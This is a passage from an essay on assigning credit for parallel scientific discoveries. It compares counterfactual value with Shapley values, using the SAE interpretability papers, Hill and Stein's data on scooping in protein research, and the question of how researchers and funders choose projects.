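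The most important objection for the cases in this history is that parallel discoveries may share a cause. The calculation for the SAE papers removes one team but keeps the Conjecture report, without which both teams might have been delayed. Sharkey's guess at his report's counterfactual value was modest, but its upper end of four months is more than six times the 19 days between the two papers that followed.

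### Dividing the credit

When either of two teams would have made a discovery without the other, their counterfactual values can add up to less than the discovery was worth. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the example of Newton and Leibniz. If one had not invented calculus, the world would still have had it from the other, so each has a counterfactual value of zero, even though calculus was worth a great deal and nobody else invented it.

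He prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, give each the value that their arrival adds, and average over every possible order. For calculus, with a total value of 1, there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Newton adds | Leibniz adds |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, Leibniz | 1 | 0 |
| Leibniz, Newton | 0 | 1 |
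| Average | ½ | ½ |

The shares always add up to the total, and people who contribute equally get equal shares. The orders are hypothetical, so the shares don't depend on who actually came first.

The same arithmetic works for the SAE papers if time counts. If the central claim was worth one unit for each day the field had it in the five years after Cunningham's paper came out, the total is 1,825 units with that paper alone or with both papers. With Anthropic's paper alone, which came out 19 days later, the total is 1,806.

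- **Counterfactual value:** Cunningham's team gets 1,825 − 1,806 = 19 units, and Anthropic's gets 0.
- **Shapley credit:** Cunningham's team gets the average of 1,825 and 19, which is 922. Anthropic's team gets the average of 1,806 and 0, which is 903.

Counterfactual accounting thus assigns 19 of the 1,825 units and leaves the rest unassigned. Shapley credit assigns all of them, and the 19-day lead is worth about one percentage point.

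It also offers a way to credit the shared cause. If the Conjecture report was indispensable and either team was enough to finish the job, the report completes the result in four of the six possible orders of arrival, those where at least one team came before it, so it gets two thirds of the credit. Each team completes the result in only one order, when it arrives directly after the report and before the other team, so it gets one sixth. Sempere gets the same split for a job vacancy with two equally good applicants, where the organisation that created the post gets 66.66% of the value and each applicant gets 16.66%. With $n$ teams able to follow up, the report's share would be $n/(n+1)$. But the calculation probably gives the report too much credit, because not even Sharkey claimed that it was indispensable.

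Under Shapley credit, people also share responsibility for harm that would have happened without them. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, and the first release causes all the harm, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the harm anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but Shapley credit assigns each of them a million units of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who publishes something dangerous because a rival was about to.

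One weakness of the method is that the shares depend on who counts as a single contributor. When Sempere worked out the credit for a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated, the charity was credited with 250,000 vaccinations if the government counted as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counted as ten agencies, each of them necessary. Counting a lab's 25 authors separately could shift the balance between the lab and a small outside team in the same way.

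Sempere argues that people who maximise their Shapley credit for the money they spend will together do the most good. In his best example, twenty people can either work on one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual value in the joint project is 100, so people maximising counterfactual value would choose it and achieve 100 in total, instead of the 200 they could achieve separately. Each person's Shapley credit is 5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so people maximising Shapley credit would choose the separate projects.

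Shapley value favors the wrong choice in a different case. Suppose two teams are certain to solve a problem worth 1, and a third can either join them or do something else worth 0.2. If the third team joins, its Shapley credit is a third, which is more than 0.2, but the total value is still 1. If it does the other project, the total is 1.2. Counterfactual value favors the right choice here, because joining adds nothing.

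*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley credit for situations in which people cooperate to produce value, and calls it indisputably correct in a footnote. A critic replied that bad counterfactual estimates should be replaced with better ones, and that Shapley values are useful mainly for assigning credit afterwards and judging track records. The three-team example supports the critic. When the other teams' plans are fixed, a newcomer should ask what joining would add. If everyone is still deciding, a group that can coordinate does better to plan together as a single contributor, in which case its Shapley value and counterfactual value are the same.

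### What it costs to come second

Hill and Stein measured how scientists actually divide credit. They found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had finished the same protein structure before any of them could see a rival's. Because the losers had already done the work, the difference between the winners' and losers' later outcomes is almost entirely the effect of being late.

| | Effect of coming second |
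|---|---|
| Chance of publication | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Chance of a top-ten journal | 20% lower |
| Citations over five years | 21% lower |
| Share of the two papers' citations | 44% |

A split of 56 to 44 is much nearer to Shapley credit than to winner-takes-all. Papers that came out within a month of each other had no difference in citations, while those published eight months later received about half as many. The study excluded races with gaps of under two weeks as ties, so the SAE papers, 19 days apart, would barely have qualified. On this evidence, Anthropic's team should have lost no citations by publishing second.

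Scientists are far too pessimistic about being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project. The biologists put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the actual rate in the archive was about 3%. They expected to lose 59% of their citations if they were scooped. Their estimates were too pessimistic even when compared with the most similar real races, in which the projects were very promising and the defeats came early.

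In the five years after losing a race to publish, scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work, and newcomers received 34% fewer. When a well-regarded lab beat a lesser-known one, it took 65% of the citations to the two papers, but when the lesser-known lab won, it took only 46%. If AI safety works the same way, an unaffiliated team that beats a famous lab should expect less than half of the attention, and one that loses should expect about a third.

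Protein structures have one right answer, and they are studied in a secretive field where four out of five survey respondents rarely or never post a preprint. AI safety researchers mostly post their work as soon as it is ready, which makes a long overlap between projects less likely. Most of the penalty for publishing second in biology came from which journal published the paper. Among papers in the same journal, the second received only 4% fewer citations, so a field that reads preprints and forum posts may penalise lateness less.

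In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that competition makes researchers rush the most promising projects. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams on less important proteins, and their work was significantly worse. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2–6 billion since 1971 on improving first attempts. In interpretability, researchers would rush the checks, such as the control on a random network that Cunningham's team didn't run.

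### Choosing a project and judging one

Someone choosing a project needs an estimate of how many others will succeed at it. If each team has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in time, and $n$ teams are already trying independently, another team adds

$$p(1-p)^n$$

to the chance that somebody solves it. With $p$ = 30%, a team working alone adds 30 points, a second adds 21 and a sixth adds 5. On a hard problem with $p$ = 5%, the first adds 5 points and the sixth still adds almost 4. Duplication is therefore wasteful when a problem is easy and, as Merton argued, useful insurance when it is hard.

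A question's importance matters as much as how many other people are working on it. Suppose the answer to a popular question is worth 10 units a year and the answer to a neglected one is worth 1. Answering the popular question six months sooner than someone else would have is worth 5 units. If the neglected question has a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, answering it is worth 4.7 units if the answers matter for 5 years and 25 if they matter for 40. So the advice to avoid anything that someone else might find is sound for people who care about the long run, but doubtful for those who expect to have only a few years.

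Crowding is at least partly visible. In the summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Wiblin lists reasons why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, and reasons why it still needs people. Nanda has mentored many newcomers to the field, so the first list is a useful hint about where $n$ is large. An outsider can also ask a lab's researchers whether they are working on something, though the researchers may not be free to answer.

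Funders need different measures for different decisions. When deciding whether to make a grant, they need to estimate what would happen without it, including what the applicant would do instead. Sempere thinks GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reasoned this way when it listed the Iodine Global Network as a standout but didn't recommend it. If another organisation would have taken its place, the network had zero counterfactual value but half the Shapley credit.

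Paying only for counterfactual value after the work is done would be a mistake. Each SAE team's work would look almost worthless. If the teams had expected a funder to judge them this way, either might have dropped the project because the other was working on it, and if both had, there would have been no result. Shapley credit avoids this problem and gives a large share of the credit to whoever supplied the question.

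Singletons, discoveries that only one person makes, need patient funders. One reply to the 2024 post described Barbara McClintock, who found in the 1940s that some genes move around the chromosomes of maize. Most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biology confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. She could carry on because the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post that didn't require her to teach or win grants from her peers. The commenter admitted that most people whom a field ignores are wrong, and that a funder looking for the next McClintock has to judge the work without the experts' help.
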